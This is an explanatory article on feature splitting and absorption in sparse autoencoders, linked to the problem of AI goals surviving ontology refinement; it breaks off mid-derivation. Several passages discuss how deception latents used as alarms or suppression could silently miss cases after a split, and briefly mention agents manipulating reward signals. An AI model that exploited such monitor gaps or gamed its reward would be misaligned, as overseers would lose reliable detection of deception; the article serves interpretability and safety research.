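# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders as a small-scale model of concept refinement

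## Sparse autoencoders and the splitting of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, by combining a few components from a large set. The set is called the SAE's dictionary, and each component is called a latent. A language model's internal activity consists of many numbers with no obvious meaning. Researchers hope that each latent will represent something a person can recognize, such as Arabic script, a famous bridge, an error in computer code or an act of deception.

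Feature splitting often appears when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activity. Where the small dictionary had one latent for mathematics, the larger one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry, and none for mathematics in general. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the effect its name in one of the first detailed studies of SAEs on a language model.

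### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, with several hundred entries in a small model and thousands in a large one. This list is called an activation vector, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry.

Single entries make poor units of meaning. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Directions in the space are better units. The classic evidence is word arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender and another for royalty. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes from such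 cases to say that an activation is roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A property that the network represents in this way is called a feature. The hypothesis is an approximation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, reviews evidence that some models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures, though the interpretation of those circles is contested.

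A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

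Rarity matters because overlap causes the most error when features are active together. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength *t*, a reading along its own direction gives *t* and readings along the other two give −*t*/2. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers the input exactly. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when no feature is active.

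### How an SAE works

In a trained language model nobody has a list of the feature directions. An SAE is a way of estimating one. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $f(x)$ lists the activity of every latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most of those activities to zero. In the simplest design it is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A latent fires when its activity is above zero. Each latent also has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by activity, plus a constant. Each latent therefore has an encoder, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it does.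 Training adjusts the two separately, so they may end up describing different concepts.

Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser description is usually less accurate.

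Designs differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design uses an L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activities, which is easy to train with but also weakens latents that should fire strongly. The TopK design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* most active latents on each input. The JumpReLU design of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they fire.

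A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has four latents, with these decoder directions:

| Latent | Decoder direction | Activity on (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Computer code | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Law | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Cookery | (0, −1) | 0 |

In this example, the encoder uses the same four directions, with a ReLU and no constants. A passage from a French statute produces the activation (3, 2). The encoder computes 3, −3, 2 and −2, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Two of the four latents remain active, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), with no error.

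With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is 0.2 × (3 + 2) = 1. Subtracting 0.1 from every encoder output before the ReLU changes the reconstruction to (2.9, 1.9). The squared error rises to 0.02, but the penalty falls to 0.96, so the total loss falls to 0.98. The L1 penalty therefore favors a slightly inaccurate reconstruction with smaller activations, a shrinking effect that TopK and JumpReLU avoid. A fifth latent of unit length, pointing directly at (3, 2), would reconstruct the activation on its own with a penalty of about 0.72. Penalty reductions of this kind drive splitting and related effects.

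The width of an SAE is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. A lower L0 means a sparser description. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs, with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. All three had an L0 below 300, and their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

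The researcher chooses the width of a dictionary, so width is not a count of the concepts in the network. About 65% of the latents in the widest of those dictionaries never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, and others may overlap. A lower loss does not guarantee better concepts either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but would reveal no structure. It therefore helps to distinguish a "latent", which is a unit of the dictionary, from a "feature", which is a property that the network represents. Much of the literature, including the Anthropic papers, uses "feature" for both.

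### Splitting and absorption

Splitting typically involves concepts that form a hierarchy. One concept is the parent of another if it is present whenever the other is. Mathematics is the parent of algebra, for example, because every passage of algebra is also a passage of mathematics. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a "math" latent in a small dictionary that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and other latents in a larger one. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the set of inputs that activate the broad latent is approximately the union of the sets that activate the narrow ones, and the narrow sets barely overlap.

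After a complete split, no latent represents the parent feature, but the parent's direction remains in the reconstruction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) explain this using the example of punctuation in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. When a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, each new latent's decoder direction includes the general punctuation direction, since a comma, for example, is always a punctuation mark. The language model may still be using the general concept, even though the dictionary no longer has a latent for it.

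Researchers record the activations of one fixed language model and train dictionaries of different widths on the recordings. Splitting is therefore a difference between two descriptions of the same network, and what it reveals about the network is open to dispute. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of fine-grained features exists and that a small dictionary summarizes it coarsely. On that view, a split uncovers distinctions that the network was already making. A more skeptical view is that the training objective produces splits whenever concepts form a hierarchy. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) states that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies".

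Sometimes the parent latent survives in a larger dictionary but no longer fires on some of the inputs it used to cover. For example, a latent may fire on female names such as "Mary", "Jane", "Sarah" and "Lily". A larger dictionary may add a separate "Lily" latent whose decoder direction already includes the female-name direction. Firing both latents on "Lily" would then be redundant, so the general latent comes to fire on all female names except Lily. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found the Lily case in a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of width 300, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of width 1,000, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", and a specialized latent fired instead.

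Absorption is probably more troublesome than plain splitting for anyone who relies on a latent. Chanin and colleagues regard plain splitting as often harmless because the pieces are easy to find, as when a "starts with L" latent divides into one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Absorption is harder to notice. The examples on which the latent fires most strongly still look right, and someone who inspects only those will not see the ones it misses. Missing a name in a children's story does no harm, but Chanin and colleagues worry about the same gap in a latent that is supposed to track bias or deceptive behavior.

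A larger dictionary can also gain latents in ways other than splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe novel latents, which carry information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and composition, in which separate concepts merge. For example, a small dictionary might cover three colors and three shapes with six latents and fire both "blue" and "square" on a blue square. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, and fire only "blue square". Composition can look like splitting if we consider only "blue", which now has three successors, but the two original concepts were independent and neither was the parent of the other.

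### Three ways to test a latent

A latent's label, such as "deception", is a guess based on the inputs that make the latent fire. Researchers often use three techniques to check such guesses, and each tests something different.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. To build one for deception, a researcher collects activations from deceptive and honest passages and fits a weighted sum of their entries that separates the two groups. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique as a way to see what information each layer of a network makes available. Probes can also serve as an independent check on SAEs. If a probe detects a concept in cases where the corresponding latent does not activate, the latent has missed something. A good probe score does not show that the network uses the information. Shi and colleagues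 note that probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. Nor does a poor score prove that the information is absent. In one of their examples, two rare features share a single dimension, and a linear readout recovers at most half the variance of each, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

Ablation is a more direct test of whether the network uses a latent. The researcher sets the latent's activity to zero, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how the output changes. Careful versions also add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the missing latent is the only difference. Bricken and colleagues ablated a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fired. In an example passage, removing the latent made the model worse at predicting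 every token of Arabic script and slightly better at predicting a period. This is evidence about the concept's behavioral role, meaning the effect of its representation on what the network does.

Steering raises or lowers a latent's activity to change the model's output. Templeton and colleagues fixed a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed activity, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also steered a latent for errors in code. Raising it on a correct program made the model invent an error message, and forcing it far below zero on a faulty program made the model give the output that the program would have produced without the fault. Ordinary text never pushes a latent to ten times its normal maximum, so steering shows what a latent's direction can do but is weaker evidence of what it usually does.

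Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception and power-seeking, and manipulating them changed what the model wrote. They warned against reading too much into the existence of such latents, since a model can represent lies without telling any. Suppose a developer sets an alarm on the deception latent, or suppresses it to keep a model honest, and then moves to a dictionary ten times as wide. The new dictionary may have separate latents for fraud, bluffing and white lies, or a deception latent that doesn't activate on flattery. It is not obvious which of the new latents the alarm or suppression should target, or whether targeting all of them would catch the same cases and have the same effect. The same problem would arise for any system whose goals or rules refer to concepts that later split into finer ones.

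## What ontology refinement is and what a small-scale model of it must show

Writers on AI safety described the general form of the deception-alarm problem more than a decade before *Towards Monosemanticity*. An agent describes the world with a set of concepts, its ontology, and its goals refer to those concepts. If the agent later learns a better way to describe the world, it may be unclear what the goals now require. In ontology refinement, the mildest change of this kind, the agent divides its old concepts into finer ones but does not discard them.

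### De Blanc's translation of a utility function

The usual starting point is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A programmer writes a utility function, which gives each state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The states belong to an ontology that the programmer understands, but the agent later adopts a more accurate one. In de Blanc's example, an agent trained in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but in a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all.

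De Blanc rejects avoiding the problem by stating the goal purely in terms of the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same when the ontology changes. People who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

His own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. The old model is $O_0$ and the new one is $O_1$. For each action $x$, the matrices $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ hold the two models' transition probabilities, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ hold their observation probabilities. Both models have the same possible actions and observations, which provide a basis for comparing them.

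The translation starts from the new model. A map $\phi$ assigns to each new state $s$ a probability distribution over the old states $t$, and the value of the new state is the average of the old values:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{t\in O_0}\phi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Take a new state, translate it into old terms, apply the old model's prediction for action $x$, and translate the result back. The outcome should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. The mismatch is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other. The method chooses both maps to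 minimize the total:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(As printed, the two observation terms contain an extra map that doesn't fit the matrix dimensions, so the form above follows De Blanc's prose.) The procedure uses only how the states behave, not their names. A method that needed names would be of little use, because a learned ontology comes without labels.

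De Blanc tried the method on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Standing at the right end has utility 1 and standing anywhere else has utility 0. The agent then discovers that there are five places. A search program, which started from random guesses and kept any small change that helped, found several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this map:

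| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end inherits utility 1 and the other places get 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect. If the second and third old places had been worth 4 and 8, the middle of the new corridor would have been worth about 6.

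Translating from the old model to the new and back preserves more than translating from the new to the old and back. In the first case, the end places return to themselves, and the two inner places do so about 85% of the time. In the second, the middle of the five places returns to itself only 28% of the time and lands on each neighbor about 36% of the time, because the old model is coarser and cannot hold every distinction the new one makes. De Blanc describes both round trips as close to perfect recovery, which overstates the second result.

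The corridor is a very small test, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. The corridor is also not quite a case of refinement, since the new middle place overlaps two old ones. In a strict refinement, every new state falls under exactly one old state. The map therefore contains only zeros and ones, and each new state takes the value of the old state it falls under.

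### Diamonds, carbon-14 and happiness

Later writers called this task ontology identification. It means finding, in a new world model, the things that an old goal referred to. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who want a system to produce diamond. They score outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the system's world model. Then the system develops nuclear physics, and the basic objects in its world model become protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool no longer finds any carbon, so the system is indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely, and its choices depend on the tiny probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist after all.

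A person would say that "carbon" had always meant a nucleus with six protons. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and says that no one has proposed a formula for it. Even with this sensible rebinding, the original goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, since carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky compares this to the question of how much chimpanzees matter. Once people describe minds in terms of brain regions and abilities, they have to decide how to value a mind that has some of these and lacks others. Redefining the category therefore settles a question of value. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them in the new ontology.

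Yudkowsky expects the problem to arise much earlier than the physics in these stories suggests, when a system merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. That case is closer to what happens in an SAE, where pressure for a sparse description encourages splitting.

Both writers also think that a capable agent would describe the world at several levels at once, using wings to design an airplane and atoms to do chemistry. Soares suspects that solving ontology identification will require a better understanding of such multi-level models. In a multi-level model, refining a concept need not remove the parent. "Deception" could remain in use alongside "fraud" and "bluffing", and a goal stated in terms of deception would still refer to something. A dictionary that splits a concept completely no longer has the parent, and one that absorbs it keeps a parent that misses some cases.

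Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, uses a broader term, model splintering. In the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he defines it as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone built a goal or reward function. *Reward splintering for AI design* uses happiness as an example. Happy people tend to have a sense of well-being, smile genuinely, show certain brain chemistry and say "I am happy" in surveys. These signs go together today but may not always, and a system that learned its reward from ordinary cases has no basis for choosing between them once they separate. Splitting deception into fraud, bluffing and white lies is different, because every white lie is still a deception, at least in the old sense of the word, while someone who smiles without any sense of well-being may not be happy at all.

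### Refinement, expansion and replacement

Philosophers who study decision-making have distinguished refinement more precisely, in their work on growing awareness. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or to buy. At first the tenant considers that the rent could go up, or that it could stay the same or fall. With two choices, that makes four possibilities. Then the tenant realizes that the landlord might sell the apartment, which makes six. This is expansion, because a sale is incompatible with everything the tenant had considered. Next the tenant realizes that interest rates might rise, which would matter only to a buyer. This is refinement, because it divides each of the three possibilities that involve buying in two, for a total of nine.

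The formal definition represents each possibility as a list of the basic statements that are true in it, and compares the lengths of these lists. Expansion adds possibilities without lengthening any list, whereas refinement lengthens at least some, as when "buy, rent rises" becomes "buy, rent rises, interest rises". Refinement also requires the strict version of de Blanc's map, in which each new possibility belongs to exactly one old possibility and every old possibility has at least one successor.

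The distinction between refinement and expansion separates dictionary changes that can look alike. Latents for algebra and geometry that replace a mathematics latent may be refinements. Novel latents are closer to expansion because they carry new information. Composition is harder to classify, since a "blue square" latent only shortens a description that was already possible with the smaller dictionary.

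De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), rejects the line between refinement and expansion, arguing that all growth in awareness is refinement, an increase in the ability to tell things apart. On this view, we could suppose that the tenant always had a vague possibility called "something else happens", and that the thought of a sale divided it. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can grasp a possibility that stands for every other way the world might be. The dispute matters less for goals than it might seem, because even if "something else" was a possibility all along, the tenant is unlikely to have given it a considered value that the prospect of a sale could inherit. In an SAE, the nearest equivalent of "something else" would be the reconstruction error, which contains whatever the dictionary fails to describe.

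Refinement can also change what an agent believes about its old categories. Several economists and philosophers have defended Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that new awareness should not change the relative probabilities of old, mutually exclusive possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson offer a counterexample. Someone expects a foreign film to be either a thriller or a comedy, and then realizes that the difficulty of the language matters too. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably simple, and simple language suggests a thriller. The new distinction only subdivided the old possibilities, yet a thriller is now more likely relative to a comedy. Steele and Stefánsson say little in their book about what should happen to values, because they take an agent's ends as given.

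In replacement, by contrast, the old concept turns out to refer to nothing. Armstrong's example on AXRP is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. *Ontological crisis* describes a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals built on that faith no longer make sense. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses "warrantless goals", such as finding a sister who does not exist. Dividing the old concept more finely doesn't help in these cases, because there is nothing to divide. Someone has to ask what the goal was for and whether anything else would serve the same purpose. De Blanc's procedure might not reveal the problem, because it returns the best available map even when that map is poor. The only warning would be a large remaining mismatch.

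The diamond example falls in between. Carbon atoms exist, though they are not fundamental. Describing a carbon atom as protons, neutrons and electrons divides a thing into its parts, while distinguishing carbon-12 from carbon-14 divides a kind into narrower kinds. Only the division into kinds is refinement in the sense that matters for feature splitting. An SAE could therefore model the distinction between carbon-12 and carbon-14, but not the discovery of nuclear physics or the discovery that there is no ether, which are probably the harder parts of the problem.

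### Why the old value does not fix the new ones

Even the easier part has no automatic solution. Suppose an agent's utility function gives deception a value of −10, and the agent then learns to distinguish fraud, bluffing and white lies. Of the deceptions it encounters, 50% are fraud, 30% are bluffing and 20% are white lies. Here are two ways to assign values to the three kinds:

| Assignment | Fraud | Bluffing | White lies | Average at 50%, 30%, 20% | Average at 10%, 30%, 60% |
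|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Uneven | −17 | −5 | 0 | −10 | −3.2 |

Both assignments average −10, the old value, at the original mix. For the uneven one, 0.5 × (−17) + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −10. If fraud falls to 10% of cases and white lies rise to 60%, the even assignment still averages −10, but the uneven one averages −3.2.

They also lead to different choices in individual cases, whatever the mix. Suppose a fraud would gain an agent 12. An agent with the even values would come out ahead by 2, so it commits the fraud, while an agent with the uneven values would lose 5, so it refrains. If avoiding a white lie means giving up something worth 2, the first agent avoids the lie and the second tells it.

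Requiring the three values to average −10 gives one equation in three unknowns, so two of the values can be chosen freely, and with *n* kinds, *n* − 1 can. De Blanc's method always gives the even answer in a strict refinement, because each kind inherits its parent's value. Whether that answer is correct depends on what the programmers meant, which the number alone does not show. It is correct if they meant that deception is bad as such, to the same degree in every case. If −10 summarized their reactions to a sample that was half fraud, the uneven answer may be closer to what they wanted.

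More evidence could narrow the choice. If the programmers had rated deception at −10 in one setting and −3.2 in another, and the agent knew the mix in each, the agent could rule out the even assignment. But an agent that had only the concept of deception could not have recorded the mix, so it would have seen the same act receive different ratings for no apparent reason.

A similar ambiguity arises when researchers measure a latent's behavioral role. Suppose ablating a deception latent changes some measure of a model's output by 10 on average. Three narrower latents might each have an effect of 10, or their effects might be 17, 5 and 0. The average cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have to ablate each narrower latent separately or repeat the test on a different mix of inputs.

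Some splits may not matter to the goal. According to *What's a good ontology?* (2015), how good a concept is depends on the goal it serves. SAE training optimizes for accurate and sparse reconstruction, which is not a moral goal. A deception latent might split by language or genre, much as "starts with L" split by letter case, and each successor could then reasonably keep the old value. The underdetermination matters when the split happens to match a difference that people care about.

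### Four requirements for a laboratory model

*What's a good ontology?* also proposed studying large changes of ontology in "toy" computational situations and described de Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt. A toy model is useful only if it keeps the parts of the problem that make it difficult. A toy model of refinement must therefore meet four requirements.

The finer concepts must cover the old one. Nearly every case that fell under "deception" should fall under at least one of its successors, and the successors should add few cases that were never deception. Part of the concept has been lost if many old cases fall under none of the successors, and the change is partly an expansion if the successors add many new cases. The labels for this test need to come from a source other than the latents under study, such as people or a linear probe, because a small dictionary's deception latent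 may have missed cases.

Researchers must also be able to recover a map from the old concepts to the new ones. De Blanc worked from the structure of the two models and ignored the names of their states. The same standard suits SAEs, because a latent's name is only a guess. Researchers could match latents by their decoder directions or by the inputs on which they fire. The map can include partial matches, as the middle of the corridor shows, but it should hold up on inputs that weren't used to build it. Without that test, a researcher could find three plausible successors for almost any latent.

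The model must include something that depended on the old concept, so that researchers can test what happens to it after refinement. In de Blanc's corridor this was the utility function. An SAE has no utility function, so the substitute could be an alarm that goes off when the deception latent fires, a steering intervention that suppresses the latent, or the latent's own effect on the model's output. One of these can fail while another still works. For example, the successor latents might still detect every deceptive passage but no longer give control over deceptive behavior. None of these substitutes is a value in the full sense, so a successful transfer would show that a detector or a means of control survived refinement, but not that a goal did.

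Finally, the learner itself must change, not only an observer's description of it. A birdwatcher who learns to tell two similar warblers apart has refined an ontology, but the birds haven't changed. An agent in de Blanc's sense makes new predictions and plans because its own concepts have changed. Feature splitting has the most trouble meeting this requirement, because training a wider SAE doesn't change the language model.

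## Why dictionaries split and absorb concepts

When two dictionaries of different widths are trained on the same language model's activations, their differences come from the training objective, the number of latents, the training data and the random initialization. Researchers study these causes with synthetic data. They choose the feature directions, how often each feature occurs and which features occur together, then build each input by summing the directions of the features present in it. After training an SAE on these inputs, they can compare its latents with the features they chose.

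### A parent and one child

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on four features with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

The researchers then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one. It still occurred on 5% of inputs, but only when the parent was also present. The SAE learned the two unrelated features correctly, as before. But the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became the sum of the parent and child directions.

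A short proof explains the result. Let $p$ and $c$ be the parent and child directions, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The two latents have these encoder and decoder directions:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $p-\delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child's | $c$ | $c+\delta p$ |

If the parent occurs alone, its latent has activity 1, the child's latent has activity 0, and the reconstruction is $p$. If both occur, the parent's latent has activity $1-\delta$ and the child's has activity 1, so the reconstruction is

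$$(1-\delta)\,p+(c+\delta p)=p+c.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, because the child's latent supplies whatever the parent's latent leaves out.

The penalty is not the same for every value. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, so the average total activity of the two latents is

$$0.20\times 1+0.05\times\big[(1-\delta)+1\big]=0.30-0.05\,\delta.$$

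Full absorption lowers the L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The mean number of active latents falls by the same amount, but only when absorption is complete ($\delta = 1$), because until then the parent's latent still fires weakly. With an L1 penalty, each small step toward absorption lowers the loss, so gradual training can reach full absorption.

These figures ignore the length of the child's decoder direction, which at full absorption is the sum of two unit vectors at right angles and so has length √2. Most training methods fix the length of decoder directions at 1 or weight each latent's activity by that length, since a latent could otherwise reduce its penalty by firing weakly along a very long direction. The norm-weighted penalty at full absorption is 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.271. The saving shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.029, but the penalty still falls steadily as absorption increases.

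This is the same kind of saving that a fifth latent offered in the French-statute example. Reaching $p+c$ through $p$ takes two steps of length 1, while the diagonal takes a single step of length 1.41. Absorption needs no extra latent for the diagonal, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the child's latent can point along the diagonal.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this family of dictionaries, with features at right angles, equal strengths and no constants. Within the family, absorbing is better than not absorbing, but some quite different dictionary could be better still. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a stronger result for two nested features and an ideal encoder, from a research agenda called MAIS. It proves that the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the diagonal,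 which is full absorption.

### Partial absorption

Real concepts vary in strength, and a single diagonal latent fixes the ratio of parent to child. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly, its latent continued to fire on some of the shared inputs, but only enough to correct that ratio:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
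| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The effect also persists when the hierarchy has exceptions. In another experiment, 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent. The parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone.

Suppose deception is the parent, flattery is the child, and the deception alarm goes off when the deception latent reaches half its usual strength. With the values in the table, the alarm would miss every case of flattery. At 0.67, it would catch them, though with less margin than for other deceptions. Someone who checked only whether the latent was above zero would see a much smaller problem with the table's values and none at 0.67.

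Absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also observed it in a version of TopK, using a larger set of 12 features. In TopK, representing parent and child with one latent leaves room for another latent to be active.

### Why hierarchies are unstable

The parent's latent survives absorption but disappears in splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both outcomes from one condition that a dictionary must meet if no small change can improve it. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder that finds the best activities for every input.

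For two latents A and B, the condition concerns the inputs on which A is off. Divide B's activity $b$ by its average over all inputs, $\bar b$, and subtract 1, so that "off" becomes −1. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two decoder directions. Then

$$-\cos\theta\ \text{ must lie within the range of }\ \frac{b}{\bar b}-1\ \text{ on inputs where A is off.}$$

In the parent-and-child example, suppose each latent matches one feature. The directions are at right angles, so −cos θ is 0. Whenever the parent is absent, the child is absent too, so the scaled activity of the child's latent is then always −1. The range contains only −1, so the condition fails. It could hold only if cos θ were 1, which would make the two directions identical.

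Under full absorption, the parent's latent fires on 20% of inputs and the child's on a different 5%. The angle θ between $p$ and the diagonal is 45 degrees, so −cos θ is about −0.71. When the parent's latent is off, the scaled activity of the child's latent ranges from −1 to 19. When the child's latent is off, the scaled activity of the parent's latent ranges from −1 to 4. Both ranges include −0.71, so full absorption passes the test.

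An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent that fires only when another one does, unless the two point in the same direction. Latents that never fire together can easily satisfy the condition. Splitting produces such latents by giving each child its own and dropping the parent's. Absorption produces them by keeping the parent's latent only for the remaining cases, such as all dogs except labradors, so Dorrell treats it as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

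Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it on the kind of web text used in training, but violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent that marked French loanwords in English text fired throughout French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent fired. This made the two latents parent and child, although they were separate on the training data.

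A map from old concepts to new ones could fail in the same way. Latents that split deception into distinct kinds in English news stories may overlap in legal documents or in another language. The fresh inputs used to test the map should therefore differ in kind from those used to build it. Passing this test is necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient.

### Composition

The diagonal shortcut works without a hierarchy, so it also explains composition, as in the earlier example of the blue square. If each feature has strength 1 and all the directions are at right angles, describing an object takes a total activity of 2 with the dictionary of six separate color and shape latents, but only √2, or about 1.41, with the dictionary of nine combinations. Both dictionaries reconstruct the object perfectly.

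Composition saves as much per object as absorption saves per shared input, but it needs more latents, three more in this example. With ten colors and ten shapes, it would need 100 latents instead of 20. In a narrow dictionary, those extra latents are usually more useful for other features, so composition becomes more attractive as width grows. Dorrell cites a 2024 argument by Till that an SAE with enough latents should represent combinations of features rather than the features themselves.

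The reduction in penalty also depends on how often features occur together. In the experiment with four independent features, the common feature and any given rare one occurred together on 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25% of inputs. A fifth latent for that combination would have lowered the average penalty by about 0.007. Absorption lowered the penalty by four times as much without an additional latent, because the child occurred on 5% of inputs, always with the parent.

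Composition also complicates the map from old concepts to new ones. Suppose deception and subject matter are independent features. A wide dictionary might then replace a deception latent with latents for deception about money, about health and about love affairs. Each would also be a successor of the old latent for its subject, so it would have two parents in the old dictionary. De Blanc's map gives every new state a share of old states, but a map for composition would have to let "deception about money" belong entirely to both of its parents.

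### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

The small dictionary may misrepresent a concept even before any splitting occurs. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features. When the features occurred independently, the latent represented the more common one and ignored the other. Otherwise it often mixed the two, which the paper calls hedging.

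In the hierarchical case, the parent occurred on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. The latent's direction was mostly the parent's, with a component of the child's about a quarter as large. A calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose that the encoder and decoder share one direction, tilted from the parent toward the child by an angle $\varphi$. The average squared reconstruction error is then

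$$0.20\,\sin^2\varphi+0.05\,(1-\sin 2\varphi).$$

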